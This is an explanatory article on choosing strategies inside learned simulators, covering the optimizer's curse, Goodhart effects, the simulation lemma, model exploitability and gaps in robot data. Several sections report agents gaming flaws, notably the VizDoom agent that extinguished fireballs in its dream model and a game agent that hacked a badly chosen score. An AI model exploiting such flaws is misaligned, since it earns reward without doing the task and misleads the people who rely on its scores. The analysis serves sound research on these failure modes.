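# Optimising strategies in learned world models: methods, validation and failure modes

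## Choosing a strategy inside a simulation

Many decisions are too expensive to settle by trial and error in the real world, so people build a simulation, run many candidate strategies in it and choose the one that scores best. Trading firms choose rules for placing orders this way, and robotics teams choose the software that moves a robot's arm. Increasingly, engineers build the simulation by training a neural network on recorded experience to predict what will happen next, rather than writing down how the world works themselves.

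Searching a simulation for the best strategy has a weakness that more computing power does not fix. Every simulation has errors, and some of them make strategies look better than they are. A search for the highest score tends to select those strategies and pass over the ones that errors make look worse than they are. The chosen strategy can therefore look excellent in simulation and fail in use, even when the simulation matches all the available records.

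### States, actions and returns

Suppose a shop resets its price every Monday. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the shop's stock, the time of year and a competitor's price. The *action* is the price the shop sets. The *transition* is the step from this week's state to next week's, given the action. It usually involves chance, so a full description gives a probability for each possible next state. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the step went, here the week's revenue. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "charge 12, but 9 when more than 500 units are in stock". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, a strategy is called a *policy*.

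One good week is seldom the aim. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the shop simulates or plans, say 52 weeks, and the *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The total that a strategy earns over the horizon, its *return*, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with one term for each step up to the horizon. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. At γ = 1 all weeks count alike.

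A *rollout* is one simulated run of a strategy, from a starting state up to the horizon. At each step, the strategy picks an action and the model predicts the reward and the next state, from which the strategy picks its next action. After the first step the model is working from its own predictions, so an early error affects every later step. The *simulated return*, which the search maximises, is the total reward the strategy earns in the model, averaged over many rollouts if chance plays a part. The *real return*, which the user of the strategy gets, is the total it earns in reality.

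### Hand-built and learned simulators

In a hand-built simulator, a programmer writes the transitions as rules, such as the equations of motion for a robot arm or the procedure by which an exchange matches buyers with sellers. In a learned simulator, the transitions come from data. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition of a world model used in reinforcement learning, which is a learned transition function that predicts the next state from a state and an action, together with a predictor of the reward. Other fields use the term more loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) criticises the use of the same name for a video generator producing impossible flames, a language model improvising a game and a physics engine. The narrow definition is the useful one for choosing strategies, because a search needs something that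 takes an action and returns its consequences.

Written rules can be read and checked, and good ones hold in situations that nobody has recorded, but they leave out whatever the programmer did not know or could not express. A learned model can pick up things for which nobody has usable rules, such as how a crumpled cloth folds when two grippers pull on it. However, it lacks evidence about situations outside its *coverage*, the range of situations and actions represented in its training data. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, offer a learned simulator of two-armed robots that anyone can steer from a browser. They warn visitors that if they push the arms where the training data never went, "the cloth will look strange". A search that uses only the score does not detect this kind of error, which a person watching the screen would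 notice.

People accept these risks because real trials are slow, costly or dangerous. In robotics, the main complaints are time and expense. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), each new task or environment can require substantial manual work on physical hardware, where failures are slow to find and costly to recover from. SceniX, whose system turns one physical task into many simulated variants, joined World Labs in July 2026. Robotics teams use these variants to train control software and test changes to it before running anything on a robot.

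Driving strategies must also handle situations that are dangerous and rare. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million real driverless miles and billions of simulated ones. It adapted its newest simulator from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. (Google has since introduced a successor, Genie 4, as Deutscher (2026) reported in late October in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*.) Engineers can simulate a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Waymo says the breadth of the video training lets the simulator go beyond its own fleet's limited experience. However, a simulated elephant may not move as a real one would, and The Decoder's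 *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

In finance, a live trial costs money and moves the market. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, report that market makers, the firms that continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell, stress-test their quoting strategies in simulators before deployment. Proprietary trading firms do the same with strategies that trade on a predictive signal. The paper's own simulator is partly hand-built and partly learned. Noble and colleagues chose by hand which events can occur in the order book (the queue of outstanding offers to buy and sell), then used two years of market data to estimate how often each event occurs in each condition of the book. They also made the simulated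 market respond to the user's own trades, because a simulator without such a response "overstates profits and understates risk". Other simulators are fully learned. In *M3* (2026), a model generates orders one after another and passes them to a matching engine for execution.

### The order of work

Practitioners in different fields follow much the same steps. They first define the decision: the available actions, the reward, the time horizon and the current strategy, which serves as the baseline. Next they write a model by hand or fit one to data, and search in it for a strategy with a high simulated return. They constrain this search, for example by penalising the reward wherever the model is unreliable or by limiting how far the new strategy may move from a trusted one. They then test the candidates under many *scenarios*, each with different settings for the uncertain facts, because a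 strategy that does best under one set of assumptions may do badly under another. After that they compare the simulated results with real outcomes, at first on a scale where a failure would do little harm. Monitoring continues after deployment because a new strategy creates situations that the old data did not contain. The results are often used to update the model for another round, a cycle known in reinforcement learning as the Dyna loop.

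### A shop that raises its price too far

A careful person can do the first three steps correctly and still get no useful result, as a small example shows. To keep the arithmetic short, the shop sets one price p for one week and has plenty of stock. The horizon is a single step, the strategy is the number p, and the return is the week's revenue.

The shop has charged prices between 8 and 12 in the past. Its records show that the number of units sold falls by 2 whenever the price rises by 1, and the line

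demand = 100 − 2p

fits all of its data exactly. That line is its world model. Predicted revenue is price times demand, p(100 − 2p) = 100p − 2p². The slope of this curve is 100 − 4p, which reaches zero at p = 25. At that price the model predicts sales of 50 units and revenue of 1,250, against the 912 that the shop earns at its highest price so far, 12.

Real demand follows the line up to a price of 15. Above 15, demand falls by 10 units for each increase of 1 in price instead of by 2, perhaps because a competitor's product becomes the better buy. The shop would sell 70 units at a price of 15, 20 units at a price of 20, and none at 22 or above.

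| Price | Revenue in the model | Revenue in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 672 | 672 |
| 12 | 912 | 912 |
| 15 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 16 | 1,088 | 960 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0 |

The best real price is 15, which earns 1,050. The search recommends 25, which earns zero, because it relies on the model, and the model wrongly ranks 25 above 12. This is called *model exploitation*.

The whole loss comes from one wrong prediction, about how many people buy at prices that nobody had ever charged. The model has no error on its data, so a test on held-back weeks would have found no error either. More data of the same sort would not have helped, because the straight line and the real demand curve coincide everywhere between 8 and 12. The records contain no noise, which rules out the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of many uncertain estimates to be an overestimate. The loss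 is also not due to *reward hacking*, which would mean the shop was maximising the wrong quantity, because revenue is what the shop wants.

The wrong price that the search picked is also the one that the model overrates most. Above 15, the gap between predicted and real revenue widens as the price rises. From 22 on, nobody buys, so the entire prediction is error. Predicted revenue peaks at 25, so the error peaks there too. The search landed exactly on the largest error only because of the numbers in this example, but searching a model generally tends to favour options that the model overrates.

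The model was still useful because it correctly showed that 12 is too low, even though it was wrong about how far to raise the price. A shop that stayed within its tested range would charge 12 and forgo 138 a week. A shop that raised the price by 1 each week and compared sales with the prediction would find the model correct at 13, 14 and 15. At 16 it would sell 60 units where the model predicts 68. That shortfall is a clear warning, and the shop would still bring in 960 that week, more than it earned before it started raising the price.

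### The agent that stopped the monsters from shooting

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the first well-known example of choosing a strategy inside a learned model. In *World Models*, they trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a video game, then tested it in the real game. The idea of pairing a controller with a learned predictor goes back to Schmidhuber's 1990 work, and Zidan and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with reviving it for deep learning.

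The game was a scenario in VizDoom, a version of the shooter *Doom* that programs can play from the screen image. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the player stays alive. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average over 100 consecutive runs exceeds 750 steps.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that moved at random, then used the recordings to train two networks. The first compressed each screen image into 64 numbers. The second, which kept a memory of earlier steps, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. This second network was the world model, and they called the game it generated a dream. The strategy was a linear formula with only 1,088 adjustable weights, which took the compressed image and the world model's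 memory as input and returned a move. They tuned the weights for survival time in the dream using an evolutionary search, which tries batches of weights and shifts towards those that score well.

In the first experiments, the search found a strategy that survived without dodging fireballs. The agent moved in ways that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements extinguished it. No such moves exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons. First, the world model only approximates the game (it could not keep the number of monsters right), so it sometimes generates sequences that break the game's laws. A strategy that leads into states far from the training data will encounter more of these sequences. Second, the strategy received the model's internal memory as input, which is like letting a player read the memory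 of the game engine. This made it easier to find moves that manipulated the model.

Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. The world model predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulation draws from that range. At a low temperature the simulation is nearly deterministic, while at a high one fireballs move unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that depends on the simulation responding in exactly one way stops working when the response varies. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between runs.

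| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Someone who had only the dream scores would choose the agent trained at 0.10, which came within a few steps of the maximum. In the real game, that agent has the lowest score in the table, slightly below random moves, although that gap is small compared with the spread of scores.

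In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the simulation never sampled the continuation in which a monster shoots, whatever the agent did. Almost any strategy would have scored near the maximum, so there was nothing to learn. This result is often told as a story about a cunning agent, but it reflects a broken model more than a clever search. The moves that put out fireballs are the clearer case of exploitation, because the search found particular behaviour that made the model go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still retells that part of the story as an agent winning the modelled game through a flaw in the model.

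Adding noise helped considerably. The agent trained at 1.15 survived 1,092 steps in the real game, well above the threshold for solving the task. It lasted longer there than in its own dream, which the added noise had made harder than the game. At 1.30 the real score dropped to 753, barely a pass, although the agent played more consistently. The dream scores fall with each increase in noise, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Finding it required runs in the real game, which were easy to do here.

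Ha and Schmidhuber also acknowledged that their task was simple enough for random play to provide the data needed to train a usable model. For harder tasks, they proposed running the improved agent in the real environment, recording what it encountered and retraining the model, because an agent can observe some parts of such an environment only after learning to reach them.

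## Why a search finds the model's mistakes

The shop in the pricing example lost its revenue because of one large, systematic error in the model. When the errors are small and random, a search still overestimates the return of the strategy it picks, and the overestimate grows as it tries more strategies. Errors too small to notice in a single step can add up over a long rollout. A model that estimates every strategy's return closely can still rank two strategies in the wrong order.

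### The highest of many estimates

Suppose a firm simulates 100 strategies, each of which would really earn 100. Its estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of the estimates fall between 90 and 110. The highest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, or about 125. The strategy with that estimate still earns only 100, because choosing the highest estimate favours strategies with large positive errors.

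Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They considered someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate, where each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for its own option. Such a person will be disappointed on average, whatever the shape of the errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Write E for an estimate and V for a true value. Then

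E(picked) − V(picked) ≥ E(picked) − V(best) ≥ E(best) − V(best)

where "picked" is the option with the highest estimate and "best" is the one with the highest true value. The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the picked one. The errors have no influence on which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment, which therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the errors never lead the search to a worse option.

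The disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a slowing rate. When all options have the same true value, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It reaches about 2.5 with 100 options and 3.9 with 10,000, and an automated search can easily try 10,000 options.

Equal true values are the worst case, because even a perfect search could not find a better option. The table shows three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Its figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a programming error made the disappointment in the original article too small. At a gap of one standard deviation, for instance, the original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

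| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The gaps and disappointments are in standard deviations of the error.)

Automated searches often sit near the top of this table because they try many slight variants of one strategy, whose true values are close together. But these variants also share many of their errors, which makes a search less likely to pick one because its estimate is too high. If a simulator overstates demand by the same amount for every strategy, all the estimates rise together and the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate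 is too high, in which case a search will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average.

Running more rollouts per strategy removes only part of the error in its estimated value. More runs average out the luck of individual simulations, but if the model learned a wrong transition from limited data, every rollout repeats that error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that a second, independent estimate of the chosen strategy is free of selection bias, provided that it played no part in the choice. A fresh batch of rollouts in the same model therefore removes the bias from lucky runs but not from the model's errors, which also influenced the choice.

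### How much to take off the winner's estimate

Real strategies differ in quality, so suppose that the true values of the firm's 100 strategies also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 100. The estimates now vary for two reasons, and their standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The winner's estimate is about 100 + 2.5 × 14.1, which is 135. With normal distributions, its expected true value is

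average + s²/(s² + e²) × (estimate − average)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner earns about 118. The search was worth doing, because a strategy picked at random earns 100 on average. But only half of the apparent gain was real, and a simulator without errors would have found a strategy worth 125.

Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change which strategy wins. It can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others, as is usual with a learned model, because its errors grow where data are scarce. For example, one strategy might have an estimate of 135 whose error has a standard deviation of 20, and another an estimate of 125 whose error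 has a standard deviation of 5. The fraction is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so their expected true values are 107 and 120, and the second is the better choice despite its lower estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by the shrunken estimates gives, on average, a true value at least as high as choosing by the raw ones.

Companies that test product changes on random groups of users have the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes picked for launch often have inflated effect estimates and invalid confidence intervals, and proposes a form of shrinkage to correct this.

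The correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary. Someone who assumes too wide a spread will shrink the estimates too little and still be disappointed. A firm can estimate the variance of the true values by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates (here 200 − 100 = 100), but this assumes the errors are unrelated to the true values.

### Heavy tails and patterned errors

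Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Suppose instead that 99 of every 100 estimates are exact, but the hundredth strategy triggers a glitch in the simulator that adds a false bonus of several hundred to many thousands, regardless of the strategy's true value. True values again average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. If any candidates trigger the glitch, the search selects the one with the largest bonus, and its true value is 100 on average.

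| Strategies tried | Chance of at least one glitch | Real value of the winner without glitches | Real value of the winner with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 115 | 114 |
| 20 | 18% | 119 | 115 |
| 100 | 63% | 125 | 109 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 132 | 100 |

When the model has glitches, trying more than about 20 strategies makes the result worse. A search over 1,000 strategies does no better than picking one at random, even though the strategy it selects has a simulated return in the thousands.

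Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They model a search as accepting only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold, and they assume that errors and true values are independent. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors have a tail lighter than an exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit.

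An earlier essay by two of the three authors, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, gives the intuition. With a normal distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high estimate most probably comes from a fairly good strategy combined with a fairly large error in its favour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high estimate is more likely to come from a single enormous error than from such a combination. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier relative to that of the goal.

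It is an open question whether the errors of world models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. This is indirect evidence about reward models and doesn't cover predicted transitions. Learned simulators do have an obvious source of extreme errors, because a rollout that reaches states without training data can produce almost any reward unless the designer has capped the reward.

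The assumption of independence matters at least as much as the tails. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called it implausible, arguing that a proxy typically works in the ordinary situations that suggested it and fails in others. World models fail this way too, as the shop's model did at prices the shop had never charged. A search can do worse on average than a random pick only if independence fails.

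Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to errors that depend on the true value. For normal distributions, they replace the shrinkage fraction with

(s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c)

where c is the covariance between true value and error, which is negative if the model tends to overrate bad strategies and underrate good ones. They prove the result for true values that vary more than the errors do, and in that case the fraction is always positive. The same arithmetic applies outside that case, where the fraction can turn negative. Suppose that the true values have a standard deviation of 10, the errors have one of 20, and the correlation between them is −0.75. Then c is −150 and the fraction is −50/200, or −0.25. The estimates have a standard deviation of 14.1, exactly as in the earlier example, and the best of 100 again has an estimate of about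 135. But its expected true value is now 91 instead of 118, which is lower than that of a random pick. The firm could not tell the two cases apart by looking at the estimates. A driving simulator that leaves out skidding would have errors of this sort, since it overrates the fast strategies that skidding makes bad.

Every distribution in that example is normal, so light tails do not protect against this. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true value is smallest. Harder selection then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

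### Small errors over many steps

So far, each strategy has had one estimate with one error, but a rollout chains many predictions together. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the gap between a strategy's simulated and real returns when each step is nearly right.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ (delta) be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. At δ = 0.01, one could run reality and the simulation side by side so that a step starting from the same state would end in the same state at least 99 times in 100. The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … that the discount factor gives to all future steps. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and it is also the highest return that any strategy could earn. If the model predicts rewards exactly,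 the lemma states that

|simulated return − real return| ≤ δ × h × (h − 1)

for every strategy. An error of at most x in each predicted reward adds at most x × h.

The error in predicted total reward can grow roughly with the square of the horizon, h. At each of about h steps, the simulation has a chance δ of departing from reality. After a departure, all the remaining steps may be wrong, and they carry about h steps' worth of reward. Halving δ therefore offsets only about a 40% increase in the horizon.

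Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original formula overstates the damage at long horizons. It counts new departures at full cost even when the simulation has already left reality, so it can exceed the highest possible return. They tracked how much the real and the simulated distributions of states still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. Adding up the reward that can be lost outside the overlap gives a smaller limit, which with exact rewards is

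δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1))

For a model with δ = 0.01, the two versions compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, and highest possible return | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit | Their limit as a share of the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

This limit cannot be lowered, because some problems reach it. One example is a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down and nothing afterwards. It has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, but the training records happen to contain no breakdowns and the model predicts none. At γ = 0.99, the simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50, even though the model would be right 99% of the time in one-step tests.

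The lemma compares the same strategy in two worlds. A search, however, picks the strategy that is best in the model, which may not be the best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the limit, because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best strategy by up to the full limit and too high for the chosen one by as much. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.7 out of a possible 10.

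In most problems, model errors do less harm than in the worst case. A wrong forecast of the shop's stock matters only until the next delivery, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A search removes some of this protection because it favours strategies whose errors all raise the predicted return. If the engineer could also choose how hard to run the machine, a search in the model would run it at full speed, since nothing in the model ever breaks. Short rollouts limit this kind of damage, but they leave out later consequences.

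### Two strategies in the wrong order

An error in the estimated return does harm only if it changes which strategy the search picks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) therefore defines model exploitation solely by how strategies are ranked. A world model is *exploitable* if some strategy A earns more than another strategy B in reality but less than B in the model. A simulator that overstates every return by 30% is not exploitable, because the ranking stays the same, but one whose errors never exceed 0.1% is exploitable if those errors reverse the order of two strategies with nearly equal returns.

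They then ask when a model that differs from reality can avoid every such reversal. The answer comes from comparing slopes. Consider a strategy that faces two situations and chooses between two actions in each. Its probabilities of taking the first action, x in one situation and y in the other, describe it completely. Suppose the real return rises by 3 per unit of x and by 1 per unit of y near the current settings, while the simulated return rises by 3 and by 2. Each pair of slopes is a *gradient*, an arrow that points in the direction of steepest rise. The two arrows are only about 15 degrees apart, so the model looks like a good guide.

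Lowering x by 0.01 and raising y by 0.02 changes the simulated return by −0.03 + 0.04, a gain of 0.01, but changes the real return by −0.03 + 0.02, a loss of 0.01. The old and new settings are therefore a reversed pair. A step like this exists whenever the two arrows point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

A model can escape only if the two arrows point the same way at every setting. In the harder half of their proof, Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that such a model ranks all strategies exactly as reality does. This half relies on the fact that, in a finite problem, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the strategy's action probabilities. If two such functions agree on a small patch of strategies, they agree everywhere.

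The resulting theorem covers any set of strategies that contains an *open subset*, which means at least one strategy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Such a set always contains a reversed pair, unless the model and reality rank all the strategies identically or one of the two gives every strategy the same return. Looking only at good strategies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all strategies within any fixed margin of the best. It holds for nearly deterministic strategies too. The theorem does not cover a short list of fixed strategies, or a rule with three adjustable numbers in a problem with thousands of situations, because neither contains an open subset.

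The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will fail. The pair may differ by a negligible amount, as it does in the example, and the search may never choose between the two. A search that follows the steepest increase in simulated return would raise x and y in the ratio 3 to 2. A first step of 0.03 in x and 0.02 in y adds 0.13 to the simulated return and 0.11 to the real one, so following the model still improves the real return. The danger is greater near the end of a search. Close to the maximum simulated return, the model's slopes are almost zero but the real slopes usually are not, so the last small gains in simulation can reduce the real return by more than they add to the simulated one.

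### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

The definition follows one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. In their version, the transitions stay the same and there are two reward functions, the true one and a proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if some strategy scores higher than another under the true reward but lower under the proxy. Kwa and colleagues recall a well-known case in which a program trained on a badly chosen score to play a boat-racing or similar video game got a high score without completing the course.

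 No prediction about the game was wrong there. In Ha and Schmidhuber's dream, the goal was right and the predictions were wrong.

More data about what happens next can correct a world model, but not a reward that measures the wrong thing. A real trial helps to tell these two failures apart. If the measured reward falls well short of the simulated reward, the model's predictions were probably wrong. If the two rewards match but the people who wanted the result are unhappy with it, the reward was wrong.

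Skalse and colleagues had already proved that reversals are unavoidable for rewards on any strategy set with an open subset, but their method does not carry over to models. The return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is linear in them, but it is nonlinear in the transition probabilities because each one affects every later step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the argument about gradients to cover both cases.

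Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that any instance of model exploitation can be used to build an instance of reward hacking, by constructing a proxy reward that favours whatever the wrongly preferred strategy does more often. The reverse construction can fail. If the reward depends only on the action, and each strategy always repeats a single action of its own, then the transitions don't affect the return, so a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two strategies but a wrong model cannot. They also show that for any finite set of strategies, apart from degenerate cases, some proxy reward ranks the strategies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for example by treating some strategies as tied. There is no such guarantee for models, and they leave open which finite sets allow it.

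### How far ahead a model can safely look

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable and mostly harmless, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It sets a tolerance ε (epsilon) and counts a reversal only if A beats B by more than ε in reality while B beats A by more than ε in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

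The proof builds on Lobel and Parr's limit. Suppose one strategy scores more than ε above another in the model but more than ε below it in reality. The model's errors on the two strategies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This is impossible if the limit is ε or less. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

At a tolerance of 1, the most that a strategy can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33, so making the model ten times as accurate extends the horizon only about threefold. But a fixed tolerance is stricter for longer horizons, because the possible return grows with the horizon. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible return, the limit is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about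 112 for an error of 0.001.

Many individual problems allow a longer horizon, although no such horizon is safe for all problems. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the guarantee with actual reversals in a three-state problem at γ = 0.9. One model put up to 64% of the probability in the wrong place, and its largest reversal was 4.35, against a theoretical limit of 8.52. Another had an error of 81% and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. A third, with an error of 14%, produced no reversals among the strategies they compared. They had made this model by mixing the true transitions with random ones, which weakened the effect of every action but did not change the order of the strategies.

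These comparisons also show that δ predicts trouble poorly, since the model with the largest error had a smaller reversal than the one with 64%. δ is also hard to obtain in practice because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including those without data. A good average score on held-back records therefore does not bound it. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, whereas prices and a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

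For such quantities, δ also treats a near miss as a complete miss. A model that predicts sales of exactly 68 units when the shop will sell exactly 67 has put all its probability on the wrong outcome, so δ is 1. The safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is then 2 steps, although a forecast that is off by one unit would be accurate enough for most shops over a much longer horizon. The formula is more useful for understanding how accuracy and horizon trade off than for setting the horizon for a particular model.

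## Building a model that is accurate where decisions depend on it

A learned model can't be accurate for every state and action, so its builder has to choose where to accept errors. The training data determine which states and actions the model covers, and the training target determines which errors fitting reduces most.

### What a log of past behaviour can teach

Coverage depends on which actions were taken in which situations. A shop's records may include many busy weeks and many weeks at a price of 8, but no busy week at a price of 8. A strategy that always takes the same action in the same situation leaves gaps like this everywhere. Its log can help predict what happens if the strategy continues, but a search evaluates other actions, and for those the model can only extrapolate from the nearest data.

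A model fitted to the log can also be wrong about actions that the log contains. Suppose the shop's manager charges 12 in weeks when a festival fills the town and 8 in ordinary weeks, and the records leave out the festival. Demand is 100 − 2p in an ordinary week and 120 − 2p in a festival week, so a higher price reduces sales in both. But the records show 84 units sold at 8 and 96 at 12. A model fitted to them, demand = 60 + 3p, predicts 3 extra sales for each increase of 1 in price, and a search in it would raise the price without limit. The model makes no error on held-back weeks, because the manager set those prices in the same way.

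The festival is a *confounder*, a hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome. Adding it to the records removes the false pattern, but the data still contain no festival week at 8 and no ordinary week at 12, so the shop cannot use them to isolate the effect of price. It could measure that effect by choosing between the two prices with a coin flip each week for a while. If half the weeks have a festival, average sales will be about 94 at 8 and 86 at 12, which matches the true loss of 2 units for each price increase of 1. The experiment costs money, since a festival week at 8 brings in 832 instead of 1,152. Where nobody can randomise, the builder needs a record of everything the old decision-maker reacted to, and the actions must also have varied for other reasons.

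### Robot data in which nothing goes wrong

Most robot recordings come from people steering an arm through a task so that a robot can learn to imitate them. A person picking up a cup closes the gripper once its fingers surround it, so in the recordings the cup nearly always rises after the gripper closes. A video model trained on these recordings may show the cup rising even when the fingers have missed it.

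Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six world models trained only on expert demonstrations to see what happens when the actions differ from a demonstrator's. They gave the models 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks. These included exact demonstrations, demonstrations transferred to a different starting scene, slightly altered demonstrations, actions from a trained robot strategy, and samples of the movements the arms could physically make. RoboTwin, a hand-built physics simulator, ran every sequence from the same starting point as the models to supply the correct outcome, including failures. They then recovered the gripper's path from each generated video and measured its distance from the correct path, with a fixed penalty for videos in which, for example, the arm broke up or vanished.

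All six models did worse on the sequences that were not demonstrations, by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres. Adding varied actions to the training data cut every model's overall error by 19% to 48%. The added data contained the same kinds of variation as the test, so this reduction is weaker evidence about actions that neither included.

Chen and colleagues' own model, WorldSync, also learns from pairs of runs that start in the same scene and differ only in their actions. It is trained to reproduce the difference between the two outcomes, which a search relies on when it compares two actions. On ten tasks, broader data reduced the error from 0.035 to 0.026. Training on pairs, together with a second signal that ties the model's internal features to the gripper's movement, reduced it to 0.019.

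They also used the models to improve robot strategies, then ran the strategies on real robots, 25 times on each of four tasks. The original strategies succeeded in 59 of the 100 trials. Strategies improved in WorldSync succeeded in 78, and those improved in Ctrl-World, an earlier model trained in this study on demonstrations, succeeded in 61. The 17-trial gap between the two models is unlikely to be luck, but it may not come from the data alone, because the models also differ in design and training method.

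A score based only on the gripper's path misses errors in what happens to the objects it handles. The world model in *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) followed altered actions more closely than four rivals did, but human annotators still found faulty interactions, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, in 48% of its 160 test videos.

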